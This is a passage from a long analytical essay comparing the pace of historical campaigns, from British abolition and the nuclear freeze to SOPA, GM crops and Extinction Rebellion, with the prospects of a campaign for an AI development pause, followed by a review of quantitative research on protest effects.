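Winning a majority in Parliament took longer. In April 1791 the Commons rejected the first motion for abolition from William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in Parliament, by 163 votes to 88. Campaigners responded with a much larger petition drive, which collected 400,000 signatures in 1792 by the count in Oldfield's *Popular Politics and British Anti-Slavery* (1998). According to Mullen's *Henry Dundas* (2021), more than 500 petitions reached Parliament, and Wilberforce moved for immediate abolition on 2 April. Henry Dundas, the home secretary, had the motion amended to say that the trade "ought gradually to be abolished",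 and the House passed it by 230 to 85 at about six the next morning. Later that month MPs set 1 January 1796 as the date for the trade to end.

Miller's claim that abolitionists changed minds very quickly rests on these five years, and Walvin's account supports it. Walvin calls abolition "instantly popular" after 1787 and says the scale of support repeatedly surprised the organisers. But there were no opinion polls in 1792, and petitions show only how many people would sign. Many of the signers may have disliked the trade before anyone asked them. Quakers in Pennsylvania had written a formal protest against slavery in 1688 (Anthis and Anthis, 2017, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*).

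Historians also disagree about how much of the mobilisation the committee caused. Seymour Drescher treated it as a low-level lobby. Oldfield (1992) argues in *The London Committee and mobilization of public opinion against the slave trade* that the committee's work on public opinion and petitions was central. If Oldfield is right, AI campaigners have more to learn from 1792, because they can copy a committee's methods but not a spontaneous change of feeling.

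### Fifteen years to get a law

The Commons could not abolish the slave trade without the House of Lords. In May 1792 the Lords voted 63 to 36 to hold their own inquiry. They heard witnesses on six days and let the matter drop in June without a vote. The Duke of Clarence, a son of George III, argued in the Lords against any abolition, and the king privately agreed with him.

Events abroad then turned against the campaign. Enslaved people in the French colony of St Domingue, now Haiti, had rebelled in 1791, and slave owners blamed the revolt on tampering with slavery. After France declared war on Britain in February 1793, opponents could portray abolitionists as friends of the French Revolution and their petitions as a cover for subversion, which made petitioning, the campaign's most effective method, politically risky. The war also gave the government its own reason to keep the trade going,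 because from 1795 the army bought about 13,400 enslaved men to fight in the West Indies.

The planters and merchants known as the West India interest were well placed to use these openings. By Mullen's account, about 63 MPs had West Indian connections in 1796, against roughly 30 committed abolitionists. That March, the Commons defeated an abolition bill by only 74 votes to 70. Wilberforce complained that ten or twelve MPs who had supported him were at their country houses or the opera. Dundas had spoken against the bill, and Mullen counts thirteen of his allies among the 74 who voted against it.

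Dundas said throughout that he thought the trade unjust. His biographer Michael Fry accepts this, but Mullen finds that within days of the 1792 vote Dundas was negotiating privately with the planters' lobby. Dundas also insisted that colonial assemblies, which slave owners controlled, should agree to any abolition. Parliament gave those assemblies responsibility for reforming slavery in 1797, and by late 1804 only Barbados had attempted even token legislation. Saskia Bricmont, after agreeing with PauseAI, asked only for more public support, whereas Dundas already had 500 petitions and still argued for delay.

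Historians disagree about whether better tactics would have brought abolition sooner. Tom Devine says abolition in the 1790s was "well-nigh impossible". Judith Jennings follows Walvin in arguing that a better parliamentary manager than Wilberforce could have won over moderates and passed a law as early as 1793. Wilberforce himself thought no bill could have got through the Lords, and their record suggests he was right. In 1794 they stopped a bill that would only have banned sales to foreign colonies. In 1799, according to Discovering Bristol's *The final years of campaigning*, they defeated one that would only have restricted the trade to certain parts of Africa.

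UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade* records that by 1805, abolition bills had failed eleven times in fifteen years. Then Pitt died in January 1806, and Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who both supported abolition, formed a government. Napoleon was trying to restore slavery in the French islands, so abolitionists could now present an attack on the trade as an attack on the enemy. The government introduced a bill to stop British traders supplying foreign colonies, and Wilberforce's group deliberately paid it little attention. Their opponents didn't realise how much the bill would do until its third reading, when it was too late to stop it. Walvin says it undermined most of the British trade. The 1807 Act banned the rest. It passed its main votes by 100 to 34 in the Lords and 283 to 16 in the Commons.

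Both sides of the argument about AI can cite this ending. Insiders saw the opportunity and used a quiet manoeuvre to take it. But public support had also lasted through more than a decade of defeats. The committee had sent Thomas Clarkson, its chief researcher and travelling speaker, around the country again to revive the local committees, and more than 2,000 people in Manchester signed a petition for the 1806 bill.

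Mullen estimates that during the delay, from 1793 to the end of the legal trade, British ships carried more than 583,000 Africans into slavery. Abolition was still worth winning in 1807 because it protected people whom British traders would otherwise have shipped later, but a pause on AI would protect nobody if it came after the point of no return.

The campaign to end slavery itself began only in 1823. Parliament passed the Emancipation Act ten years later, in 1833, and full freedom followed in 1838. Slave owners received £20 million in compensation. More than half of the three further decades that sceptics cite had therefore passed before the campaign for emancipation began.

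The organisers of the 1820s could draw on existing activists and networks. In *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, Huzzey traces them in the port of Plymouth, where a banker who had chaired the first local committee was still active on the issue in 1814. Every man who signed an 1828 request for a town meeting against slavery had signed a similar one in 1826. Many were lawyers, doctors or clergymen who already met through professional societies and churches. These existing connections may help explain why the later campaign was shorter, though the planters also lost many of their seats in the parliamentary reform of 1832.

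### Women's suffrage, won state by state

Americans held their first women's rights convention at Seneca Falls, New York, in 1848, and the Nineteenth Amendment gave women the vote nationally 72 years later, in 1920. A collection on slow change by the Commons Library, an online resource for campaigners, quotes the social psychologist Winnifred Louis as saying that the struggle took centuries in the West, which is also fair when counting from the first demands for equality.

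The US women's suffrage movement had no national organisation until 1869, partly because of the Civil War. It then had two, because activists had split over whether to support a constitutional amendment that protected Black men's right to vote but not women's. The two organisations did not merge until 1890. The Senate voted down a women's suffrage amendment in 1887 and did not vote on one again until 1914, so the issue reached the national agenda and then fell off it for 27 years.

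Suffragists did most of their work in the states, where they typically had to persuade the legislature to hold a referendum and then persuade male voters to approve it. Carrie Chapman Catt, who led the largest suffrage organisation, later counted 480 campaigns to get legislatures to put the question to voters and 56 referendum campaigns. By 1896 women could vote in four states, and no others joined them until 1910. The liquor industry paid for some of the opposition because it expected women to vote for prohibition, but the larger obstacle was the traditional view that politics belonged to men.

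The state victories eventually made a national one possible. Each new suffrage state sent members to Congress who needed women's votes to keep their seats, and after New York joined in 1917 there were too many of them to ignore. The First World War also helped, because President Wilson could present suffrage as a reward for women's war work. Congress passed the amendment in June 1919, and three-quarters of the states ratified it within 15 months. But Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and intimidation to keep most Black women from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

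### Same-sex marriage and the wait for a majority

In 1970 two men in Minneapolis applied for a marriage licence. Minnesota's courts turned them down, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court dismissed their appeal in a single sentence. Few organisations worked on marriage for the next two decades, because gay rights groups had more urgent problems, including laws that made gay sex a crime and, from the 1980s, AIDS.

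Same-sex marriage became a national issue in 1993, when Hawaii's highest court ruled that the state would have to justify its ban. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that denied federal recognition to same-sex marriages. In 2004, Massachusetts became the first state to allow them, and thirteen other states wrote bans into their constitutions.

Persuading the public took much longer here than it had in Britain. Gallup found 27% support for same-sex marriage in 1996, a majority for the first time in 2011, and 60% in 2015. The Supreme Court legalised it nationwide that year by five votes to four. Enforcement took only months because clerks just had to issue licences. A judge jailed a Kentucky clerk who refused, and her office began issuing them without her.

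Mark and Paul Engler, whom the Commons Library also quotes, use gay marriage to illustrate Bill Moyer's idea that politics can change abruptly once most people support a demand. It fits well, since the national decision came four years after a majority first supported gay marriage. British abolition fits badly if the petitions of 1792 reflected majority opinion, but most signers could not vote, so MPs could refuse them without losing their votes.

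AI campaigners are appealing to people who can vote. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause on AGI is already broadly popular with the American public. If he is right, the campaign could skip much of the persuasion that marriage campaigners had to do, though it would still have to turn approval into votes.

### Which obstacles a pause would share

All three campaigns faced an entrenched economic interest or custom and acted for people shut out of power. Each demanded a lasting change across society and had to get past many veto points (places where someone could block the decision). All three eventually won, so they cannot show how many slow movements never did.

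The AI industry is at least as ready to spend money as the West India interest was, as Leading the Future's political funds show. Da Rui and Fournes add that governments are building AI into public services, critical infrastructure and defence, which will make it harder to impose limits on the companies supplying it. Custom is a weaker obstacle to a pause than it was to abolition. Parliament had promoted the slave trade for a century and a half before 1787, but nobody yet depends on AI models that have not been built, and a pause on more capable systems could leave today's products in use. Miller told Transformer that slavery was also deeply embedded in the economy and extremely costly to abolish, yet campaigners abolished it. That is a good answer to people who say a pause is impossible, but it does not address the objection that achieving one would take too long.

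Enslaved Africans had no say in Parliament, American women had to ask men for the vote, and gay couples needed the support of a much larger straight majority. Whether AI campaigners also speak for excluded people depends on whom they want to protect. Adults who fear dying in an AI catastrophe can already vote, which should save time. But those who campaign mainly for future generations speak for people who cannot vote or march.

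A pause could probably be blocked at more points than any of the three. Britain could ban its own slave trade without anyone else's consent, but da Rui and Fournes think an effective pause needs a treaty with support in several major powers. They list four other conditions: a visible public mandate, enough agreement among elites, a technical plan ready to use, and the capacity to turn a trigger event into political action. In 1792, Dundas warned that foreigners would carry on the slave trade if Britain stopped suddenly. Opponents of a pause now make the same argument about China.

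Britain acted first, then used its navy and diplomacy to press other countries to follow. Walvin writes that traders still illegally shipped more than a million Africans after 1807. Monitoring AI might be easier than patrolling the Atlantic. Miller argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* that states could enforce a pause because so few companies make the chips that advanced AI requires. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, though they think the incentives to continue are much stronger for AI. A president can also restrict a single model by executive action, without waiting for Congress or a treaty, as the "Fable ban" showed.

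A pause would also require less social change than the three older demands. It would restrain only a few companies, and most people would not have to live differently or accept a permanent change in who holds power. But a pause could become nearly permanent if nobody learns to control more capable systems. PauseAI UK wants an international agency to decide when development can safely resume, and governments would have to keep supporting that agency through many elections. The slow cases are therefore a much better comparison for a lasting treaty than for a short emergency halt.

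The table gives the three dates for each campaign. The agenda dates are the least certain, because officials could take up an issue and then drop it for decades, as the Senate did with suffrage.

| Campaign and starting point | Agenda | Decision | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition, from the committee of 1787 | 1788 | 1807 (slave trade); 1833 (slavery) | From 1807 (slave trade); 1838 (slavery) |
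| US women's suffrage, from the convention of 1848 | 1887 | 1920 | 1920 for most women; 1965 for most Black women in the South |
| US same-sex marriage, from the licence application of 1970 | 1993 | 2015 | 2015 |

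## Movements that influenced policy within a few years

British abolitionists got the slave trade onto Parliament's agenda in one year, but a ban took nineteen more. Other movements have won something from officials within a few years, and one got a law in 23 days. Part of the difference in speed comes from what they asked for. Some wanted to stop something that had not yet gone ahead, such as a bill or a new crop, while others wanted governments to create something that officials would then have to run, such as a treaty or a set of rules. An AI pause may take as much work to set up as the agreement that American campaigners asked for in the 1980s, even though it sounds like a demand to stop.

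### The nuclear freeze reaches Congress

In the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support them if they instead asked both countries to stop together (Wittner, *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*). Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four organisations published in April 1980, proposed that the two governments freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Neither would have to disarm first, and because their arsenals were roughly equal, neither would fall behind.

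Forsberg and a fellow activist planned a four-year campaign to recruit peace groups, then large interest groups, then the wider public, and to take the issue into elections only at the end, in 1984. To the dismay of the movement's leaders, activists in western Massachusetts moved sooner, collecting over 12,000 signatures and putting a freeze measure on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. The measure won 59% of the vote on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency, and it carried 30 of the 33 communities in those districts that voted for him.

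Many people then joined the campaign because the Reagan administration alarmed them. Reagan began a large arms build-up, and one of his defence officials said the country could recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years. By mid-1982 the freeze had active supporters in three-quarters of congressional districts. It spread so fast because churches, unions and professional bodies took up the cause. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, had helped publish Forsberg's call, so Quakers gave the movement an early network, as they had for the abolitionists.

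In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a nuclear freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York's Central Park, the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, along with Washington, D.C., and 37 cities and counties. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it, and it lost in only one state, Arizona. In California, Reagan's home state, it won by 52% to 48%.

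Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* uses White House files to show how much the nuclear freeze movement worried officials. In April 1982 the national security adviser wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge. Another aide argued that the administration could co-opt the movement only by adopting the word "freeze". Reagan said publicly that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets controlled it.

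Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a nuclear freeze resolution in March 1982, and Time reported two weeks later that 22 senators and 150 representatives supported it. Forsberg had planned to approach Congress later, but Cortright (2022), in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, writes that the campaign had little choice but to go along with the senators. Cortright, who ran the peace group SANE in those years, thinks the movement succeeded but says bluntly that its effort in Congress achieved little.

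The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the nuclear freeze proposal in the week of the Central Park rally, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982). In August the House rejected a freeze by two votes. Democrats gained seats in November, and on 4 May 1983 the new House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. The House had debated it for 42 hours, by Mackay's count in *The nuclear freeze resolution*.

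By then the resolution called for very little. It left American and Soviet negotiators to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze, according to the summary with Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that a late amendment would also have ended any freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The resolution was not binding, and later that month Congress approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* records that the Senate set aside Kennedy's version by 58 votes to 40 on 31 October.

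In March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced a rival idea, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was a plan for a shield against missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him the previous July as a reply to supporters of the freeze. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Americans became less willing to trust an agreement with Moscow. All the main Democratic candidates for 1984 endorsed the freeze, but Reagan won 49 states. The campaign lost momentum and merged with SANE in 1987.

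Maar blames the campaign's failure in 1984 partly on its rapid growth. It became so popular that politicians could say they favoured a freeze and vote for the MX missile a few weeks later. The California campaign spent about $2 million on advertisements, and one activist complained that this had done nothing to build local groups that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice.

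### How far the freeze moved arms control

The two governments never negotiated a freeze. Wittner thinks the campaign still succeeded, because it changed what Reagan said and then what he did. In April 1982, weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told George Shultz, his secretary of state, that if things got "hotter and hotter" he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, often met Western campaigners and said their ideas had influenced his. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-based intermediate-range missiles.

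Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, likewise argues that activists helped shift the US and Soviet governments from limiting weapons to reducing them. Griffith (2025), in a review of the book, admires the research but thinks it exaggerates the activists' influence. Reagan's negotiators rejected the freeze campaign's goals and held throughout to the "zero option", which would eliminate intermediate-range missiles. The administration also put hundreds of new missiles into Western Europe, then gave them up in exchange for the elimination of the Soviet ones. On this account, the build-up that the protesters had opposed led to the treaty.

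The dates give Griffith some support. Reagan proposed the zero option in November 1981, seven months before the Central Park rally, so the American campaign can hardly have caused it. Huge protests in Western Europe that autumn may have. But Maar notes that most observers at the time thought Reagan had made the offer to stall arms control. If they were right, his eagerness for a deal a few years later still needs explaining.

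Some historians respond that Reagan had always hated nuclear weapons. His remark to Shultz fits their view as well as it fits Wittner's. He tied the idea to political pressure, but a president who was comfortable with nuclear weapons would probably have answered that pressure with something much smaller.

The campaign's influence on language is well established, since Maar found officials discussing it in their own memos. Its influence on the treaties is much less certain, because they also needed Gorbachev, who came to power after the campaign had peaked. In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimates that protest raised the probability of Reagan's change of direction by 20 to 40 percentage points, and that of the later treaties by only 5 to 15. These are rough guesses from someone who had joined AI protests and spent two to four hours on each historical case.

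Some of the campaign's organisers kept going after 1984. At their 1985 conference they adopted a "quick freeze", in which Congress would stop paying for new weapons work. Cortright credits that strategy for Congress's decision to cut off money for nuclear tests in 1992. A parallel campaign helped reduce the planned number of MX missiles from 200 to 50. Counting from April 1980, the freeze reached the agenda in two years, the INF Treaty took more than seven and a half, and the halt to testing took twelve.

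### What Lovely takes from the freeze

The journalist Garrison Lovely thinks AI campaigners should copy the nuclear freeze campaign. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) praises the simplicity of Forsberg's demand. Forsberg believed that earlier campaigns against single weapons had lost the public by getting into technical arguments, and she expected ordinary people to support a halt on both sides because they could understand it. Lovely also admires the local ballots, which showed that Reagan voters supported a freeze, and the coalition, which ranged from labour unions to people who wanted a balanced budget. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman would hate it*, Lovely writes that learning how the campaign changed Reagan's position on arms control helped show that stopping AI is achievable. Irreplaceable made "Freeze AI Now" the slogan of its October 2026 walkout.

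The history best supports Lovely on how fast a movement can grow. The freeze went from three state senate districts to a third of the electorate in two years, without the internet, and local ballots gave volunteers a task they could finish. Reagan's change of mind is weaker evidence, because historians dispute what caused it. Even by Wittner's account, the arms race went on for years after Reagan softened his language. In 1988 the two governments could still scrap the missiles they had built in 1983, but an AI treaty has to come before the point of no return.

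The comparison also weakens because the cleverest part of Forsberg's demand, asking both superpowers to stop, depended on their being about equal. If American companies are ahead when an AI freeze begins, the freeze would lock in their lead and give China a reason to refuse. Reagan argued in 1983 that a freeze at current levels would remove any incentive for the Soviets to negotiate seriously. Conservatives are already reviving the old hostility to the nuclear freeze. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer calling it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

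Irreplaceable's timetable leading up to the 2028 election resembles Forsberg's four-year plan for 1984. Forsberg had four and a half years between publishing her call and election day, while Irreplaceable will have had a little over two. Although the freeze campaign had won almost every vote it put to the public, its candidate lost badly in 1984.

### Extinction Rebellion and Britain's net-zero law

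Extinction Rebellion, a British climate group that uses mass civil disobedience, seems to have influenced policy much faster. It launched in Parliament Square on 31 October 2018. In April 2019 its members blocked roads and a bridge in central London for more than a week, and police made over 1,000 arrests. On 1 May the House of Commons approved a motion declaring a climate emergency. On 27 June, less than eight months after the group's launch, a law came into force that committed Britain to net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050.

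On 15 October 2018, sixteen days before Extinction Rebellion launched, the UK government asked its advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, about a net-zero target. Ministers were responding to a report that month from the UN's climate panel on the dangers of warming beyond 1.5°C. The committee recommended the 2050 target on 2 May 2019, the day after the Commons passed a motion declaring a climate emergency. It would presumably have given much the same advice without the protests.

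Harrison thinks Extinction Rebellion brought the net-zero pledge forward by one to three years. This implies that without the protests, ministers would have waited at least a year to act on the committee's advice. They might have, since the chancellor was warning that the target would cost more than £1 trillion. But Theresa May was about to leave office as prime minister and had her own reasons to want a lasting achievement. The Commons motion is easier to credit to the protesters, because Labour proposed it within a week of the blockades. The motion was not binding, and MPs passed it without a formal vote.

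*A case for nonviolent protest* (Ozden, 2021) gives a median estimate that Extinction Rebellion prevented 16 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound spent, twelve times as much as the Clean Air Task Force, a charity that lobbies for climate policy. The range for that ratio was 0.4 to 32, so the Task Force may have been more cost-effective. Ozden had worked for Extinction Rebellion and admits to probable bias. The estimate also depends on how much credit the protesters deserve for Britain's climate targets, which is uncertain.

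Extinction Rebellion was new, but its founders came from Rising Up!, a small activist network, and had spent months giving talks to recruit people willing to risk arrest. They wanted Britain to rebuild its economy to reach net zero emissions by 2025. Parliament set a target of 2050. That target has lasted through several changes of prime minister, although the Conservative leader promised in 2025 to repeal the act that contains it. The High Court also ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for cutting emissions were inadequate.

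### How websites and their users stopped SOPA

American internet users needed less than three months to defeat the Stop Online Piracy Act, or SOPA. Its sponsors introduced the bill in the House on 26 October 2011, and a similar one was already before the Senate. Both would have let courts order American companies to cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Critics said the bills would lead to censorship and damage the internet's addressing system.

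On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia blocked access to its articles for a day to protest two US anti-piracy bills, SOPA and PIPA, and thousands of other sites joined the protest. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected about seven million signatures against the bills. Wikipedia's protest page helped readers find their representatives' telephone numbers. Several sponsors abandoned the bills that same day, and on 20 January the leaders in both chambers postponed them. Congress never revived either bill.

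The protest looked sudden because most people first heard of SOPA that week. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, founded in 1990, had fought an earlier version of the Senate bill in 2010. Senator Ron Wyden had blocked that version and was holding up the new one. Four days before the blackout, the White House said it would not support a law that risked censorship. Insiders had therefore already slowed the bills when the public joined the opposition, and a Senate vote due on 24 January gave everyone a deadline.

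The opponents had two advantages that AI campaigners lack. Some of the richest companies in the country supported them and could reach most American voters through their own home pages. The opponents also only needed Congress not to act, so once the leaders had dropped the vote, there was no agency to set up and nothing to enforce. A decade later, Congress had still not passed a law of this kind, though film and music companies continued to ask for one.

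### Florida's gun law in 23 days

On 14 February 2018 a gunman killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. Within a week, about a hundred of its students travelled to the state capital to lobby legislators. Governor Rick Scott, a Republican whom the National Rifle Association had long supported, signed a gun law on 9 March.

The law raised the minimum age for buying a rifle from 18 to 21 and imposed a three-day wait on most gun purchases. It let judges order people who seemed dangerous to give up their guns temporarily. It also paid for school security and created a programme to arm some school staff, which many of the students opposed. They had wanted a ban on assault weapons, but the Florida House voted 71 to 36 not to take up a bill for one while some of the students were on their way to the capital.

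The students had no organisation of their own before the shooting. National groups with staff and money, including Everytown for Gun Safety, could help them, and several students already had practice in debating or performing. The timing also mattered, because Florida's legislature meets for only about two months in most years and had three weeks left in its session. If the shooting had happened in April, legislators could have waited until the following year, when far fewer people would have been paying attention.

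The Parkland students asked for new rules, but Florida could add them to a working system because gun shops already ran background checks and judges already issued protective orders. The National Rifle Association sued on the day Governor Rick Scott signed the law, and a federal appeals court upheld the age limit in 2025. By then the Florida House had voted more than once to lower the age again, but the state Senate had not agreed.

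Most shootings lead to nothing like this. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a majority of US senators voted for a bill to extend background checks nationally, but it failed because it needed 60 votes. Predictions about whether an AI disaster would produce a law within weeks should take both cases into account.

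### Europe's resistance to genetically modified crops

Harrison considers the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops one of the best precedents for AI because it won without a disaster, against an industry with large profits at stake. The first shipments of GM soya from the United States reached European ports in late 1996. In March that year, British ministers had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, so many Europeans distrusted official assurances about food.

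Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth organised protests at the docks, and activists in several countries pulled up trial crops. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. This de facto moratorium came less than three years after the first GM shipments.

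Harrison says that existing movements could exploit the events of 1997 and 1998 partly because they had been mobilising against the technology since the 1980s. Counted from then, the campaign took more than ten years. It also had powerful allies, since Green parties were in government in France and Germany by 1998. In *Go Mobilize*, a longer study of these protests, Harrison expects a pause on AI to be difficult in the short run because its supporters lack such allies. Harrison also doubts that campaigns aimed at AI companies would work as well, because these companies care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms did.

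Like the opponents of SOPA, these campaigners wanted to stop something that needed official approval. Companies could not sell a new GM crop in Europe until regulators approved it, and a few determined governments could hold up approvals. The EU approved no new GM products between late 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the delay at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but European farmers still plant very few GM crops. Harrison puts the area at about 0.1 million hectares a year in Europe, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. Europe still imports GM produce, mostly as animal feed, so the campaign was more successful at preventing cultivation in Europe than at keeping GM crops out of the food supply.

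### The protests of February 2003

The largest of these mobilisations, the protests against the coming invasion of Iraq, achieved the least. On 15 February 2003, people marched in about 600 cities. Most estimates of the total turnout range from six to ten million, and the London march, with around a million people, was probably the biggest in British history. American and British forces invaded 33 days later.

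The protesters were organised. Campaigners had founded Britain's Stop the War Coalition in September 2001, and activists from across Europe had agreed on the date at a meeting in Florence three months before the protests. The preparations for war were an obvious trigger. The protesters' demand was simple, and they wanted to stop something rather than build it.

The protests against the Iraq war came too late to stop Congress from authorising President George W. Bush to use force, which it had done in October 2002. Well over 100,000 American troops were already in the region, and Bush did not have to face voters until November 2004. In Britain, Tony Blair won a Commons vote on 18 March 2003 by 412 to 149, with Conservative support, although 139 of his own MPs had backed an amendment against going to war.

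In 2003, Turkey's government needed parliament's permission to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil. Most Turks opposed the war, and tens of thousands protested in Ankara on 1 March, the day of the vote. The motion fell three votes short of the required majority, and the Americans had to give up their plan for a large northern front. The march in London was many times larger, but of the two governments, only Turkey's needed to win a vote it might lose before going ahead.

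### Why some demands moved faster

| Case | Organisation beforehand | Trigger | Stop or build | Main result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze | Peace groups and churches | Reagan's arms build-up and talk of nuclear war | Build: a verified agreement | On the agenda in 2 years; non-binding House vote in 3 | No freeze; historians dispute its effect on later treaties |
| Extinction Rebellion | A small activist network | UN climate report of October 2018 | Build: a net-zero economy | Net-zero law in 8 months, already in preparation | The target has; plans to meet it fall short |
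| SOPA | Digital rights groups and large websites | A bill close to a vote | Stop | Bill shelved in under 3 months | Yes |
| Parkland | National gun-control groups | A school shooting | Build: additions to existing rules | State law in 23 days | Yes, despite a court challenge |
| GM crops | Environmental groups, active since the 1980s | First shipments in 1996, after a food scandal | Stop | Moratorium in under 3 years | Until 2004; farmers still plant very little |
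| Iraq war | Anti-war coalitions | Preparations for an invasion | Stop | None; war began in 33 days | No result to last |

Campaigners could stop something quickly when it still needed approval, as SOPA and new GM crops did, because delay worked in their favour. Delay did not help opponents of the Iraq war in 2003, because leaders in Washington and London had the authority and troops they needed. The two campaigns that quickly won new laws also had a head start. British officials were already working on net zero, and Florida had courts and gun shops that could apply new gun rules at once. The nuclear freeze required two hostile governments to reach an agreement and check that each kept it, which they never did.

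Six cases cannot prove a rule, especially when five are well known because they seemed to work. They do cast doubt on whether a large crowd or a shocking event is enough to influence policy. Every campaign could also draw on organisations that existed before the burst of activity people remember, so the short lead times in the table leave out years of preparation.

On this evidence, a campaign for an AI pause resembles the nuclear freeze campaign. Companies generally don't need permission to train a more capable model, so they can continue if officials do nothing. Campaigners would need a binding law and probably a treaty with inspections. Some smaller demands are more like the campaign against SOPA, because they only require officials to reject a proposal. When Congress tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, opponents only needed senators to vote against the measure. A town can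 likewise refuse planning permission for a data centre.

If a licensing law required companies to get approval before training a model beyond some level of capability, campaigners for a pause could win by persuading officials to withhold approval, as campaigners against GM crops did. Such a law would take time to pass, but it would require much less than a permanent international halt, and each later campaign against a particular model could be short.

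## What studies of protest show about speed

Abolition, the nuclear freeze and the fight over SOPA are a biased sample because they are all famous. Researchers have also studied large numbers of protests, including many that achieved little. Their work suggests that protest can draw attention within days and shift votes by the next election, but the evidence that it can change policy quickly is much weaker.

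### Why famous movements mislead

Historians mostly write about movements that won. In an invented example, 100 campaigns start in the same year. Four win within three years, six win after twenty, and ninety never win. Someone who reads about the ten winners will find that 40% of them won within three years. But a campaign picked at random at the start had only a 4% chance of doing so, which is the figure the advocate with $500,000 needs.

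Historians also choose a movement's start date after they know how it ended. Accounts of British abolition begin with the committee of 1787 because it eventually won. If it had collapsed in 1793 and a new group had won in 1807, people might now think abolition took only a few years.

Failed campaigns are harder to study because a group that meets for a year and gives up seldom keeps an archive, and its members rarely write memoirs.

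Researchers can reduce the bias by collecting many cases, whether or not they succeeded. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) summarises one such study by Temper and colleagues, who examined several hundred campaigns against fossil fuel projects around the world. Of the projects they studied, 28% of coal projects were cancelled or delayed, and 26% of fracking projects were cancelled. The rate was highest for pipelines, 39% of which stopped, paused or lost key investors. The fund, which pays for climate protest, calls this highly effective. Yet most of the campaigns failed, even though they only had to stop a project. Some of the cancelled projects would have failed without protest, and the percentages don't show how many.

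### Attention fades within weeks

*Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) is the broadest study of recent American protest. It selected movements by crowd size, so it includes movements that changed nothing. Gethin and Pons searched a database of 110,000 protests and similar events between January 2017 and May 2022 for sudden jumps in protest on a topic. They found 14 movements, on subjects including guns, climate, immigration and race. The largest, the Women's March of January 2017, drew more than 4 million people within two weeks. The two smallest each drew fewer than 30,000.

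The two economists then tracked attention and opinion before and after each movement began. They measured attention with tweets and Google searches, and opinion with several surveys, including one of about 500,000 people interviewed between July 2019 and January 2021.

A change after a protest might come from the event that provoked the protest, so the researchers made two further checks. They looked separately at six movements that organisers had planned months ahead, rather than in response to a sudden event. They also compared counties that had a protest with counties that did not. This comparison better isolates the effect of a protest, but it misses any influence that spread nationwide through television or social media.

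| What they measured | Average national change after protests began | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on the topic | Up 0.9 standard deviations | About ten days |
| Google searches on the topic | Up 1.7 standard deviations | Up to two weeks |
| People naming the issue among the country's main problems | Up 0.15 standard deviations in the first month | Three to four months |
| Liberal answers on related policies | Up 0.8 percentage points | Lasting only after George Floyd's death |
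| Willingness to consider voting for Trump | No detectable change | None |

A standard deviation measures how much a quantity usually varies, so the jump in searches was very large. The rise in public concern was much smaller. For the six planned movements, it was about a third as big and disappeared after a month.

Counties that held protests did not become more liberal on the issue than counties without them. Across the surveys, Gethin and Pons ruled out an average difference of more than one percentage point. For a few movements, they could follow opinion for three years, and they found no delayed effect.

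The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. Liberal answers on racial issues rose by about 4 points nationally, and the share of people intending to vote for Trump fell by 2 to 3 points. Size alone cannot explain this, because three of the other movements drew more people. Gethin and Pons suggest that the exceptional media coverage explains the effect, but they admit that the killing, which millions watched on video, may have changed more minds than the protests did. The local effects were smaller and did not hold up in every robustness check.

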